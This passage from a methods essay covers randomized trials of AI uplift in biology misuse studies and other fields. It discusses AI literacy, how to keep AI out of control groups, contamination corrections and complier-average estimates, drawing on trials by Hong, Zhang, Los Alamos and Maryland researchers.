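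Misuse studies usually define novices by their training in biology or security. But participants also differ in AI literacy, the skill of getting useful work out of AI systems, which can affect the result as much as scientific training does. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but said the same person might succeed at the same task if given six months to learn.

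The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that people given an AI tool don't always use it well. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in METR's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026) that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a chatbot. A photograph of a cell culture might have helped them find out what had gone wrong, though Righetti thinks more data is needed to know. The low success rate with LLMs therefore reflects what those novices thought to ask the models, as well as the models' abilities in mid-2025.

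AI literacy probably improves people's performance with AI, and long reliance on AI could make them worse at doing the task without it. Studies that use the same recruitment criteria and the same model could therefore measure more uplift in 2028 than in 2025.

Researchers can screen for AI literacy at recruitment. If they admit only people who use chatbots every week, the result applies to experienced users. If they admit only people who have never used one, the result will partly measure how fast beginners learn a new tool, and such people will become rarer and less typical of the population. In a misuse study, participants should have about as much experience with AI as the attacker the researchers have in mind, and a motivated attacker in 2026 has probably practised using it.

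Researchers can also admit everyone and stratify, which means sorting participants by AI experience and then assigning them at random within each level. This matters most in small studies. If ten of twenty participants are fluent with AI, stratifying puts five of them in each of two equal groups, whereas a simple random split has an 18% chance of putting seven or more in one group.

It also allows a partial correction for refusals. Suppose a third of eligible novices are fluent and gain 20 points from the AI, while the rest gain 5, so the true average is 10. If half of the fluent people decline to take part, they make up only a fifth of the sample, and the average falls to 8. Researchers who know the fluent share in the wider population can weight the two gains accordingly and recover 10. The correction assumes that fluent people who take part gain as much as those who refuse, but METR's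 experience suggests those who take part might gain less.

Training can bring people closer to the same level, and both groups should get it. If only the treatment group has a training day, the comparison measures the effect of the AI plus a day of instruction and encouragement. However, training the control group in a tool they are not allowed to use may tempt them to use it. Some researchers may prefer to give the control group an equally long course in searching databases, in which case the study compares two packages of tool and training. A short course, such as the four hours of LLM training in Hong and colleagues' trial, also doesn't make everyone fluent.

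Adjusting the results statistically after the study is the easiest remedy but the weakest. It requires researchers to measure every participant's AI literacy before assigning them to groups. Logs of how well people prompted the model during the study can't replace this measure, because they exist only for the treatment group and researchers can't tell which people in the control group would have prompted equally well.

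How much to train participants depends on what the study is meant to measure. One interviewee complained that studies mix up how well people use AI now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. A study can measure current use by recruiting participants as they are, but training them heavily gives a closer estimate of later use, which is often more relevant to a release decision, particularly when the developer can't take the model back.

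### How far the developer case carries over

METR's developers had unusually strong reasons to refuse to work without AI. They were working on their own projects and had a faster method available, so a no-AI assignment delayed something they cared about. They could also choose which tasks to submit. A biology novice in a misuse trial has none of these reasons, because the researchers set the task, the participant has never done it before with or without AI, and nothing outside the study depends on finishing it. Hong and colleagues filled an eight-week laboratory trial with novices.

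Task withholding therefore hardly applies to most biology trials, but people can still refuse to take part. Someone who uses a chatbot for all their coursework may not want to spend weeks in a group without one, and those who agree may be less fluent with AI than those who decline. In a trial with assigned tasks, participants who dislike the rule can also secretly use AI, so in biology this reluctance may lead to contamination more than to refusal.

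Studies of experts are closer to METR's case, because experts have established ways of working and their time is expensive. An interviewee studying legal work settled for law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Righetti expects teams of biology experts to be much harder to recruit than novices. Judging their success on new research is also harder than checking whether someone has followed a known protocol. As more scientists come to use AI daily, some will presumably react as METR's developers did.

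Cybersecurity professionals are probably the most similar to METR's developers, since much of their work is reading and writing code, which the same AI agents can do. A researcher who asks them to test their own company's systems, half the time without AI, should expect the same problems METR had. Assigning a puzzle in a closed environment stops participants from withholding tasks, but people can still decline to take part.

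Researchers running misuse studies also cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals instead. Participants who agree to work without AI resemble attackers even less, because an attacker would use every tool available.

### Keeping a group without AI

If researchers set the same tasks for everyone, participants can't hold back the ones on which AI would help most. METR lists this among its options for replacing the developer trial. Fixed tasks give a clean estimate of uplift on those tasks for the people who take part, but the result now depends on the researchers' choice of tasks instead of the developers'. Becker and colleagues used real work partly because artificial tasks can favour AI. They cite an experiment that found a 56% speed-up in writing a very basic web server, a program that probably resembles much of the model's training data. A fair trial should use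 several tasks, chosen before the researchers know how well the model does on each.

Working without AI is easier to accept for a day than for months, and higher pay can compensate for some of the inconvenience. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, because the answers varied enormously and an AI model had estimated most of the salary information, but it suggests that many people would want considerably higher pay. For an eight-hour session, raising the rate from $50 to $150 an hour adds $800 per person, or $80,000 for a hundred people. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, so a study on that scale could afford the extra pay.

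Short sessions leave out anything that takes longer than a day, such as slow laboratory work, long software projects and the weeks people spend learning to use a new model. Generous pay also changes who applies. If the pay depends on success, it gives control participants a reason to cheat.

METR could also have assigned each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none, as most biology trials do. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. But METR expects this design to worsen selection bias in who volunteers, because each volunteer would face an even chance of having no AI at all. The trial would also be less precise, because with 57 developers it would compare about 28 people with 29, and differences in their ability would add noise. In the actual design, most developers contribute tasks to both the AI and no-AI conditions.

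Refusals after assignment can make a study's result very uncertain. Suppose 30 of 100 people with AI succeed. In the control group, 20 of the 100 quit when they learn their assignment, and 8 of the remaining 80 succeed. Counting only those who stayed, the control group's success rate is 10% and the uplift is 20 points, but the people who quit may have been better or worse than those who stayed. If all 20 would have failed, the control group's rate is 8% and the uplift is 22 points, while if all 20 would have succeeded, the rate is 28% and the uplift is 2 points. These are extreme assumptions, and a researcher can often narrow the range with a test of ability taken before assignment.

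When participants are scarce and differ greatly in ability, each person can serve as their own control, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Everyone does one task with AI and a comparable one without it, and half of them start with AI. If scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7, this design needs (1 − 0.7) / 2, or 15%, of the people that two separate groups would need for the same precision.

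This design suits biologists with very different careers, as long as the two tasks are equally hard. People may still refuse, since everyone must give up AI for part of the time, as METR's developers had to. Carry-over is another problem, because people who start with AI may learn something from it that helps them later without it. If the true gain is 20 points and these people keep 6 of them in their unaided task, the average measured gain falls to 17, because half of the participants started with AI. Putting weeks between the two tasks doesn't make people forget what they learned.

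### Letting everyone use AI

When people refuse to work without AI, the most direct solution is to give the control group an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, did this with a single fixed task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to achieve what people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

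This figure measures time to reach the same result, so it doesn't mean that Fable 5 users ended the day with a program 1.8 times as fast. It also comes from a single task, optimising a program's running time, which suits AI well because an agent can try a change and see at once whether it helped.

Using an older model as the control lets researchers estimate how much the newer model adds, but not the total uplift over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they are without AI (an invented figure), and speed-ups multiply, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. Refusals to work without AI have made the 1.5 hard to measure. For a developer who wants to know what a new release adds, the pilot's design is probably the best available, since few people will object to using last year's model. It can't establish whether a model has passed a threshold defined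 against the tools of 2021. The older model must also stay available and unchanged for the length of the study, which for a closed model depends on its developer.

Phased rollouts let researchers study people at their ordinary work. A company that can't give a new tool to everyone at once may start with some offices, and if the order depends on something like server capacity, the offices still waiting form a natural control group. If output rises by 30% in the offices with the tool and by 10% over the same months in those without it, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study called this an underused opportunity, and a cheap one because the company is phasing the rollout anyway.

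The estimate measures the effect of having access, whether or not people use the tool, and researchers can only use the outcomes the company records. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University, who followed more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. After the companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% on average, but the rate at which teams completed their planned tasks and features didn't change significantly. Review had become a bottleneck, and the time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%. Counting only code would have shown a large productivity gain, which is a reason to be cautious about Kwa's inference from Anthropic's code.

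Those companies also chose when to adopt agents, so early adopters may have differed from late ones in other ways. The comparison group shrinks as a rollout proceeds, and by the end of the study 95% of the companies had introduced agents. Rollouts are of little direct use in misuse research, since nobody can record how many attacks each office has planned, but they could show whether AI speeds up legitimate laboratory work that uses similar skills.

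### Recruiting continuously

Unlike a quick pre-release test, a long trial runs while the models are changing. Four new frontier models appeared during Hong and colleagues' trial, which took a team of four more than a year to set up. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies apply to each release. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep one trial open and add new participants as new models appear.

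Suppose a laboratory recruits 40 people a month, assigns half of them to the control group, and switches to a newer model every two months. Each model then gets 40 users and 40 controls from the same months. That is enough to tell a success rate of 30% from one of 5%, but not to detect smaller effects. After a year there are 240 controls. Comparing the latest model's users with all of them improves precision only if the controls from January resemble those from December, and changes in AI literacy and unaided skill are a good reason to doubt that they do.

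The biology trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so a year of continuous recruitment at that rate would cost about $6 million. The real cost should be lower, because most of the trial's costs were fixed and adding another model is simple once the participants and laboratory are in place. Continuous recruitment doesn't make people more willing to work without AI, but it lets researchers record each month how many eligible people decline and how much those people use AI. If these records show that the control group is becoming less representative of the population, the researchers can change the design before the whole trial depends on that group.

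## Keeping AI out of the control group

People who have agreed to work without AI may still use it, knowingly or not, or hear what a chatbot told somebody else.

### How AI reaches someone with "internet only"

The simplest way for control participants to access AI is through a personal phone. Blocking chatbots on a study laptop achieves little if the participant has a phone with its own mobile connection. For laboratory work, the phone may even be more useful than the laptop because it has a camera.

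AI summaries in search results also reach people who are trying to follow the rules. If 45% of searches produce a summary, which is in the middle of the July 2026 estimates, and searches are independent, the chance of making ten searches without seeing one is 0.55¹⁰, or about 1 in 400. Telling people not to use AI doesn't produce a group without AI, so researchers have to remove the summaries or accept them as part of the control condition.

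Other websites have added AI tools. Hong and colleagues excluded Reddit Answers and other AI tools from their laboratory trial, but participants could read Reddit itself. Researchers who block AI tools by address have to update their list as websites add new ones.

AI-written web pages are harder to exclude because they can appear on the same sites as human writing, and people can read them without using a chatbot. They are also less useful than a chatbot, since the reader can't ask a follow-up question. They contaminate a control group that is supposed to have the tools of 2021, but not one that is supposed to have today's internet. Researchers who want the older internet could limit searches to pages dated before ChatGPT's release, but this would exclude every genuine paper published since, and some pages carry the wrong date.

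In long studies, participants can also use AI at home between sessions. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 39 four-hour sessions spread over 58 days. Even someone who attended every session spent only 156 of nearly 1,400 hours in the laboratory, and could have asked a chatbot about the day's problems on any evening.

Finally, participants talk to each other. If someone in the treatment group mentions over lunch which material solved a problem, they may be passing on a chatbot's advice to a control participant who hasn't used an AI tool. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought this spillover was most likely in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people see each other regularly. Biology trials often recruit students from a few local universities, so some participants may know each other before the study starts.

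### Precautions in three biology studies

Hong and colleagues took the most thorough precautions of the three research teams described here. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gave participants laptops and smartphones to use during sessions. For the control group, firewalls on the devices and the network blocked all the AI tools the researchers knew of, including summaries in search results. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging apps so nobody could ask an outsider for help. The two groups worked in separate spaces. Monitoring software recorded which applications and websites people used, and safety officers were present throughout. The rules also banned studying for the tasks at home.

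Contamination can't have hidden a large effect on the completion rates reported earlier (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without). Even if no control participant would have succeeded without AI, the difference would have been only 5.2 points.

The 76 control participants were surveyed about their AI use when they finished or left the trial. Sixty-five said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two said they had used one once, and two said occasionally, meaning in no more than a quarter of sessions. Nobody reported frequent use, and seven didn't answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI didn't change any of the trial's conclusions. If all seven nonrespondents had also used it, the total would be 11 of 76, or 14%.

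The survey asked whether people had "ever" used a tool such as ChatGPT during the study, without limiting this to the study's tasks. Taken literally, the answers mean that 65 people, most of them undergraduates, avoided chatbots for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. That is hard to believe of a group that, early in the trial, rated the usefulness of LLMs at 4 out of 5 on average. Many probably thought the question was only about the study's tasks, and some may not have wanted to admit breaking a rule, so the four reported cases are best read as a minimum.

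Control participants may also have become more tempted to cheat as the study went on. Between the second week and the eighth, they became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them, while participants who had LLMs became less convinced that the tools were helping. A researcher who checks compliance only in the first week could miss this change.

Zhang and colleagues, who worked at the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, relied more on instructions and trust. Ten of their 57 novices alternated between conditions. The other 47, who had programming experience, each worked in one condition and typically did a single task. Besides the "Web" tab rule described earlier, the main safeguard was a record of AI use. The platform that hosted the LLMs recorded requests, so the researchers could see if someone used them during a control task. The platform didn't record the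 use of one research tool, Gemini Deep Research, so the researchers asked people in the treatment group to hand in their reports from it.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have used LLMs elsewhere. They consider this unlikely because most of those doing the written tasks were staff who worked in person, for hourly pay that didn't depend on their results. That argument is reasonable for the written tasks, but 82% of the participants were programmers, who did other tasks. The programmers were also paid hourly, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe them as working in person.

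The large gap in accuracy between the two conditions (the odds ratio of 4.16 discussed earlier) is also evidence that most control participants did not secretly use good chatbots. If they had, their scores should have been much closer to the treatment group's.

A few participants in the study also found questions from two public test sets posted in full online. The researchers stopped using one set early. They kept the other because few of its questions were easy to find, and asked participants not to look at the answers. Published answers can hide uplift much as chatbot use in the control group can, because anyone who finds them no longer needs the AI.

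A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, relied on directly observing participants as they worked. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five could use the internet, and five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers kept participants apart so that they couldn't copy each other.

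Having an observer in the room makes it hard to use a chatbot secretly, but in this study it also gave the control group another source of help. A specialist offered help when participants in either group got stuck, and those who failed could try again after brief guidance. One of the five control participants and three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt. After two attempts, three control participants and four with AI had finished, and a final laboratory test confirmed the intended product for two control participants and three with AI. With five people in each group, one person's luck could account for much of the difference. But a specialist's advice can also narrow the gap by replacing some of what a chatbot would have provided. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend clear rules on when observers may step in.

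### What each measure stops and what it costs

| Measure | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied devices | Chatbots on participants' own laptops | Personal phones, unless staff collect them | Equipment and setup |
| Blocked sites | Known AI tools and search summaries | New AI tools, AI-written pages, other devices | Constant updating; some useful sites lost |
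| Supervision | Visible AI use during sessions | Use at home | Staff time; observers may help or influence people |
| Separate rooms | Copying and advice during sessions | Conversations elsewhere | Space and extra staff |
| Pay that doesn't depend on success | The financial reason to cheat | Curiosity, pride, frustration | Possibly less effort |
| Amnesty questions | Nothing, but they reveal some past use | Unnoticed use, false or missing answers | Little money; no penalty for those who confess |

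Supplying devices and blocking AI sites work best together. Blocking sites only on the network doesn't affect a laptop connected through a phone, and a supplied laptop without blocking can open any chatbot. Neither measure stops people from using AI on their own phones, so staff should collect these at the door, as OpenAI did with its experts. A stricter alternative to blocking known AI tools is to allow only approved sites. This also blocks tools the researchers don't know about, but it limits participants to a small part of the internet.

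Supervision is relatively cheap when many people work in one place. A trial with 39 four-hour sessions, each held in the morning and again in the afternoon, with one supervisor in each of two rooms, needs 39 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 624 hours of supervision. At an assumed $40 an hour, that is about $25,000, a small part of the biology trial's $1.9 million cost. If 150 people each did the same 156 hours of work at home, with one supervisor for every ten screens, supervision would take 2,340 hours, and the supervisors still couldn't see a phone beside the keyboard. Remote studies therefore depend much more on participants' honesty.

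Separate rooms reduce spillover, but they need the same equipment and staffing, or the measured effect will include differences between the rooms. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested scheduling the groups at different times or recruiting people from scattered places. But if one group always comes in the morning, time of day becomes another difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues avoided this by randomly assigning people to the two groups within both the morning and afternoon sessions.

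None of these arrangements stops friends in different groups from talking in the evening. Researchers can ask at enrolment who knows whom and assign friends to the same group. This loses some precision, because friends tend to resemble each other, so ten pairs of friends provide less information than twenty strangers.

Pay affects how much a participant stands to gain by cheating. If a study offers a $500 prize for success, and AI would raise someone's chance of success from 5% to 17%, secretly using it is worth 0.12 × $500 = $60 on average. With hourly pay and no prize, it is worth nothing, and someone who finishes early may earn less. The drawback of removing the prize, as Paskov and colleagues point out, is that prizes imitate the motivation of people who badly want to succeed, as an attacker would. A compromise is to pay participants for attending and following the rules, and to recruit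 people who are motivated for other reasons, such as wanting to learn laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol.

An amnesty lets participants admit to using AI without losing money or getting into trouble. It works best after they have been paid, when they have little left to lose. The questions should be specific, because "Did you use AI?" misses people who read search summaries without thinking of them as AI. Researchers should ask separately about phones, search summaries, study at home, and advice from other participants, and ask how often and for which tasks. They should also try to reach people who dropped out, who may have found the rules hardest to accept.

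Monitoring software can check some of these answers. A browser log records whether someone opened a chatbot on the study laptop, but not what they did on other devices. If the log shows AI use that participants didn't report, the survey probably understates AI use elsewhere too. Some interviewees would exclude participants who broke the rules, but this can create a new bias if those participants differ from the rest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests documenting notable cases and discussing how they may have affected the results.

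A laboratory study with a modest budget will probably get the best value from supplying devices, blocking AI tools, collecting phones in a box and running an amnesty survey. Researchers studying people at home can't rely on collecting phones, so they should put more effort into pay and survey questions. Shorter sessions also help, because they leave participants fewer evenings to look things up.

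### When the control group is too well sealed

A control group without access to AI can also become unlike anyone outside the study. Control participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues couldn't email a biologist, post a question on a forum or read up at home, all of which an ordinary person without AI can do.

The same restrictions applied to the treatment group but probably affected it less, because its members could ask a chatbot for help when they got stuck, while the control group could only search and read. The trial may therefore have measured more uplift than it would have if participants had been free to seek human help. Hong and colleagues chose these rules to imitate a novice working without outside assistance, and an attacker who fears discovery might well avoid asking strangers. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that keeping participants apart suits a study of lone attackers,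 but that a study of groups or institutions should let people work together.

One task in the study by Zhang and colleagues suggests how much the control group's other resources can matter. Both groups received the published paper that described the method they needed. Control participants scored 0.582 and those with LLMs scored 0.534, which was not a significant difference, although LLM access improved scores on the other seven sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues think that providing the paper meant participants only had to read it, instead of doing a difficult search. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single task and part of the instructions was missing by mistake. But the explanation is plausible, and it means that a control group without AI may still have been given the most useful information the AI would have found.

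How strictly to keep AI out of the control group depends on what the researchers want to measure. To measure how much releasing a model would change what people achieve, they should let the control group use search summaries and free chatbots, and record how much they are used. Keeping AI out makes sense if they want to measure everything that AI contributes.

A study's length involves a similar choice. Paskov and colleagues write that short, tightly controlled studies better isolate the effect of AI, while long, natural ones are closer to how people use it but more exposed to contamination and spillover. A supervised afternoon session can't show whether someone would learn a laboratory technique over two months. Hong and colleagues tried to get the advantages of both by running a long trial in a controlled laboratory, but this is expensive and doesn't control what participants do in the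 evenings.

Participants know which group they are in, because nobody can give the control group a convincing fake chatbot. Control participants who believe they are missing something useful might try less hard, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. There was little sign of this in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, and 12 of 76 control participants left early or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 of 77 in the AI group.

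### What people learned before the study

All these precautions apply to what participants do after they enrol. They can't remove what people have already learned from AI or the habits they formed while using it.

Knowledge gained from earlier AI use may raise a control participant's score, but habits formed by that use may lower it. Someone used to getting direct answers may have less practice at choosing search terms, comparing sources or working through a technical paper. One control participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues wrote that the available resources were far too complex to understand and that an LLM could have simplified them. A novice in 2021 might have found them just as difficult, but would not have been used to an easier option.

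Hong and colleagues have a little evidence on the combined effect. They asked participants how much experience they had with LLMs and compared the answers with success at the one core task that many people completed. In the control group, each one-standard-deviation increase in experience was associated with an estimated 1.35 times the odds of success (confidence interval 0.84 to 2.17). Control participants who had used AI more may therefore have done somewhat better without it, but the data are also consistent with no relationship or a modest negative one. Even a clear relationship wouldn't prove that AI had taught them anything, because people who use chatbots a lot may also be better at finding information online.

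The trial itself added to this experience, because everyone took the LLM training before the researchers assigned them to groups. The exercises avoided the study's own tasks, but people in the control group had still just practised using a tool that they then had to do without.

Random assignment keeps the comparison within a study fair, but a control group in 2026 mostly consists of people who have had access to a capable chatbot and must temporarily work without it. Researchers can ask about past AI use and test unaided skill before the study starts. That test can measure how well someone works without AI now, but not how well they would have worked if chatbots had never existed.

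## Estimating how much contamination changed the result

Some people in the control group will use AI despite every precaution, so researchers have to estimate how much this changed the result.

### The dilution formula

Suppose a share c of the control group secretly uses AI and gets its full benefit. These people succeed at the treatment group's rate, p1, and the rest succeed at the unaided rate, p0. The control group's observed success rate is therefore (1 − c) × p0 + c × p1. Subtracting this from p1 gives:

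observed difference = (1 − c) × (p1 − p0)

If 30% of controls use AI, the measured difference is 30% smaller than the true one. Suppose the success rate is 10% without AI (p0) and 40% with it (p1). The controls' success rate is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%, so the difference between the groups falls from 30 points to 21, and the ratio of their success rates falls from 4 to about 2.1.

The number of people needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so contamination multiplies that number by 1 / (1 − c)², here about 2. The real increase is somewhat larger, because a success rate of 19% varies more from sample to sample than one of 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the trial needs about 29 people per group without contamination and about 70 with it.

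A control participant who asks a chatbot two questions gets only part of the benefit. If a share c of controls gets a fraction b of the benefit, the formula holds with c × b in place of c. For example, if 40% of controls get a quarter of the benefit, the result changes by as much as if 10% got all of it.

To correct a result, researchers divide the observed difference by 1 − c, which turns 21 points back into 30. The uncertainty grows by the same factor. With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 33 points before the correction and from about 12 to 48 after it. The correction cannot make an insignificant result significant, because an interval that includes zero still includes it after the division.

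Contamination can hide harm in the same way. KIRO 7's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial with 193 teachers in a Turkish private school chain. Students whose teachers received a customised AI assistant became slightly less motivated. The control teachers were free to use other AI tools, and if those tools also lowered students' motivation, the true loss was larger than the measured one.

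### What to do with people who broke the rules

The intention-to-treat estimate compares the groups as the researchers assigned them, regardless of whether participants used AI. In the example it is 21 points. It requires little beyond random assignment, results for everyone, and participants who don't affect each other's results. It is a sound estimate of the effect of assignment, but it understates the effect of using AI.

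The obvious alternative is to drop the controls who used AI, which gives a per-protocol estimate. This is reliable only if those controls would have performed like the others without AI, and they often wouldn't. Suppose AI adds 30 percentage points to everyone's chance of success, and the 30% of controls who use it are unusually determined people who would succeed 24% of the time without it. The other controls succeed 4% of the time, so the average without AI is 10%. Dropping the controls who used AI leaves a control group with a 4% success rate. The treatment group keeps its own determined people, because they were allowed to use AI, so its success rate stays at 40% and the estimated uplift is 36 points instead of 30.

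If the cheats are instead struggling participants, with an unaided rate of 3% compared with 13% for the others, the estimate is 27 points. The observed rates are 19% and 40% in both cases, so researchers can't tell from the headline result which way the error goes.

Comparing users with non-users has the same weakness. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, with 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay points out that the students who used it more may simply have been more motivated.

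Assignment can also change who finishes. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, randomised 2,440 secondary students and found that a chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised completion of a course module by 9.7 percentage points, while a generic one lowered it by 5.0. Comparing only the finishers would therefore mean comparing different kinds of students. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte treat the intention-to-treat effect of the tailored chatbot, 0.06 standard deviations, as their most robust estimate.

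The complier average effect corrects for rule-breaking without dropping anyone:

complier average effect = intention-to-treat estimate / (share using AI in the treatment group − share using AI in the control group)

When everyone in the treatment group and 30% of controls use AI, the formula gives 21 / (1 − 0.3) = 30 points. The result is the same whether the controls who used AI were determined or struggling.

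The economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin set out the conditions for this estimate in 1996. Assignment must be random, must change how many people use AI, and must affect results only by changing whether people use AI (the exclusion restriction). There must be no one who would use AI only if the study forbade it. And one person's assignment must not affect another person's result, which rules out spillover.

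The estimate applies only to compliers, people who use AI if and only if the study gives it to them. People who would use AI in either group perform the same in both, so they add nothing to the difference between the groups, and the trial can't show how much AI helps them. This matters in a misuse study because someone determined enough to get around a ban on AI is probably more like an attacker than someone who obeys it.

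### The laboratory trial

In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 76 controls admitted using AI, in up to a quarter of their sessions. Those sessions make up at most 1.3% of the control group's total (4 × 0.25 / 76). The largest gap between the groups was on a cell-culture task, which 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the controls completed, a difference of 13.6 points before rounding. Dividing by 0.987 to correct for contamination raises the difference to 13.7 or 13.8 points, so contamination at the admitted level hardly changes the result.

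People may have used AI much more than they admitted, though. Counting sessions could also understate the benefit, because one well-timed question might solve the problem holding someone up. The table shows the estimates if the true number of users was five or ten times the number who admitted it. The first set counts AI use by session, and the second is based on every user getting the full benefit.

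| Users among the 76 controls | Share of sessions with AI | Corrected difference | Share of controls with full benefit | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (as admitted) | 1.3% | 13.8 points | 5.3% | 14.3 points |
| 20 (five times) | 6.6% | 14.5 points | 26% | 18.4 points |
| 40 (ten times) | 13% | 15.6 points | 53% | 28.6 points |

The last figure would be right only if more than half the control group gained as much from secret AI use as the LLM group gained from open use. That seems very unlikely, because chatbots were blocked during sessions. A correction of one to five points is more plausible, and it is small compared with the sampling error of about 15 points either way.

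An average correction is unsuitable for the trial's main outcome, completing the whole core sequence. Only five controls succeeded, so the result depends on whether those five used AI. If two of them succeeded only because of AI, the unaided rate would be 3 in 76, or 3.9%, and the difference between the groups would change from −1.4 points to +1.2.

Hong and colleagues also report a per-protocol estimate, which covers the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. It selects people by attendance, so it doesn't correct for contamination, though readers could mistake it for a correction. In this group, 79.7% of people with LLMs and 62.5% of controls completed the cell-culture task. The p-value was 0.025, compared with 0.059 for everyone assigned, so leaving out 25 people made the result significant at the usual 5% level. Attendance may depend on how well the work is going and on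 access to a chatbot, so the result for everyone assigned is safer to quote.

### A correction that fails

A trial at the University of Maryland shows what can go wrong when researchers or readers divide the measured effect by the share of people who used the AI. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. They grouped instructors of the same or similar courses into blocks, then randomly chose within each block which instructors' classes would get a study assistant that was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew its answers from the course materials.

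Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in classes with the assistant. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report, gives the difference as 4.12 points out of 100, based on 1,353 students, and reports that only 14.63% of students with access used the assistant. If the whole loss came from those users, they lost an average of 4.12 / 0.1463, or about 28 points. That would take a student from a comfortable pass to a fail, yet about 40% of users had opened the assistant for only one session.

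The division mixes two samples, because the 14.63% uptake rate covers everyone with access, while the 4.12-point loss comes only from the same-course comparison. Bartanen (2026) notes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that use was concentrated in one or two science and technology courses, so uptake in the same-course group could have been quite different. Across all courses, where both figures describe the same students, the loss was 2.88 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. Dividing it by the uptake rate gives an implied loss of about 20 points per user.

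The same-course group made up 57% of the students in the trial. If it made up the same share of those with access, and every user was in it, its uptake would have been 14.63% / 0.57, or 26%. Even at this rough upper limit, the implied loss would be 16 points per user.

Other trials have found nothing like this. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, in schools over two years. Being assigned to it raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and they estimated the effect of a full year of active participation at 0.14. This correction roughly doubles the effect, which is believable, but its size depends on what counts as use. Since 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, counting any use would have meant dividing by 0.96, which changes almost nothing. *Instructor-designed AI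 improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains among 7,200 students from tools that instructors designed for their own classes.

The assumption most likely to be wrong in the Maryland calculation is the exclusion restriction. In *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (Maryland Today, 2026), Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and the study's senior author, said that the effects appeared whether or not students used the assistant. She suggested that offering it may have signalled that AI was acceptable, which led students to use other tools. If assignment raised the use of any AI by 40 percentage points, for example, the loss per additional user would be about 10 points instead of 28. Calculating the real figure requires knowing how much the students in both groups used ChatGPT and similar tools.

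Chance is another possible explanation. The trial had thousands of students but randomised only 30 instructors, with about 79 students each. If 10% of the variation in grades comes from differences between instructors, the standard correction for grouped data divides the sample size by 1 + 78 × 0.1 = 8.8, leaving the equivalent of about 270 independent students. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between courses, but one instructor may still mark more harshly than another.

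The results for online activity also make differences between instructors look plausible. Participation in the course platform's activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations in the same-course comparison, but Playtech reports no significant difference in the proportion of assignments students handed in or in whether they met deadlines. Online participation depends partly on how many discussions and quizzes the instructor sets, so some of the fall could have come from the instructors' habits.

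Bartanen argues that large effects from a tool hardly anyone used lack face validity, and that readers could reasonably dismiss them for that reason alone. That goes a little too far, because the offer could have changed behaviour in other ways. But Rice herself told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the university had no clear findings from the study. An earlier version of the paper, from October 2026, was titled *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. The later title refers to "access", which is more accurate because the trial randomised only access.

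Randomising whole classes probably avoided the spillover that giving the assistant to half of each class would have caused, since classmates talk to each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising at the level where people influence each other. However, randomising by class leaves fewer independent units, and a trial with few units is more likely to produce a large difference by chance.

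### Measuring how many controls used AI

All these corrections depend on an estimate of how much the control group used AI, and every method of estimating this misses some use or counts use that didn't happen.

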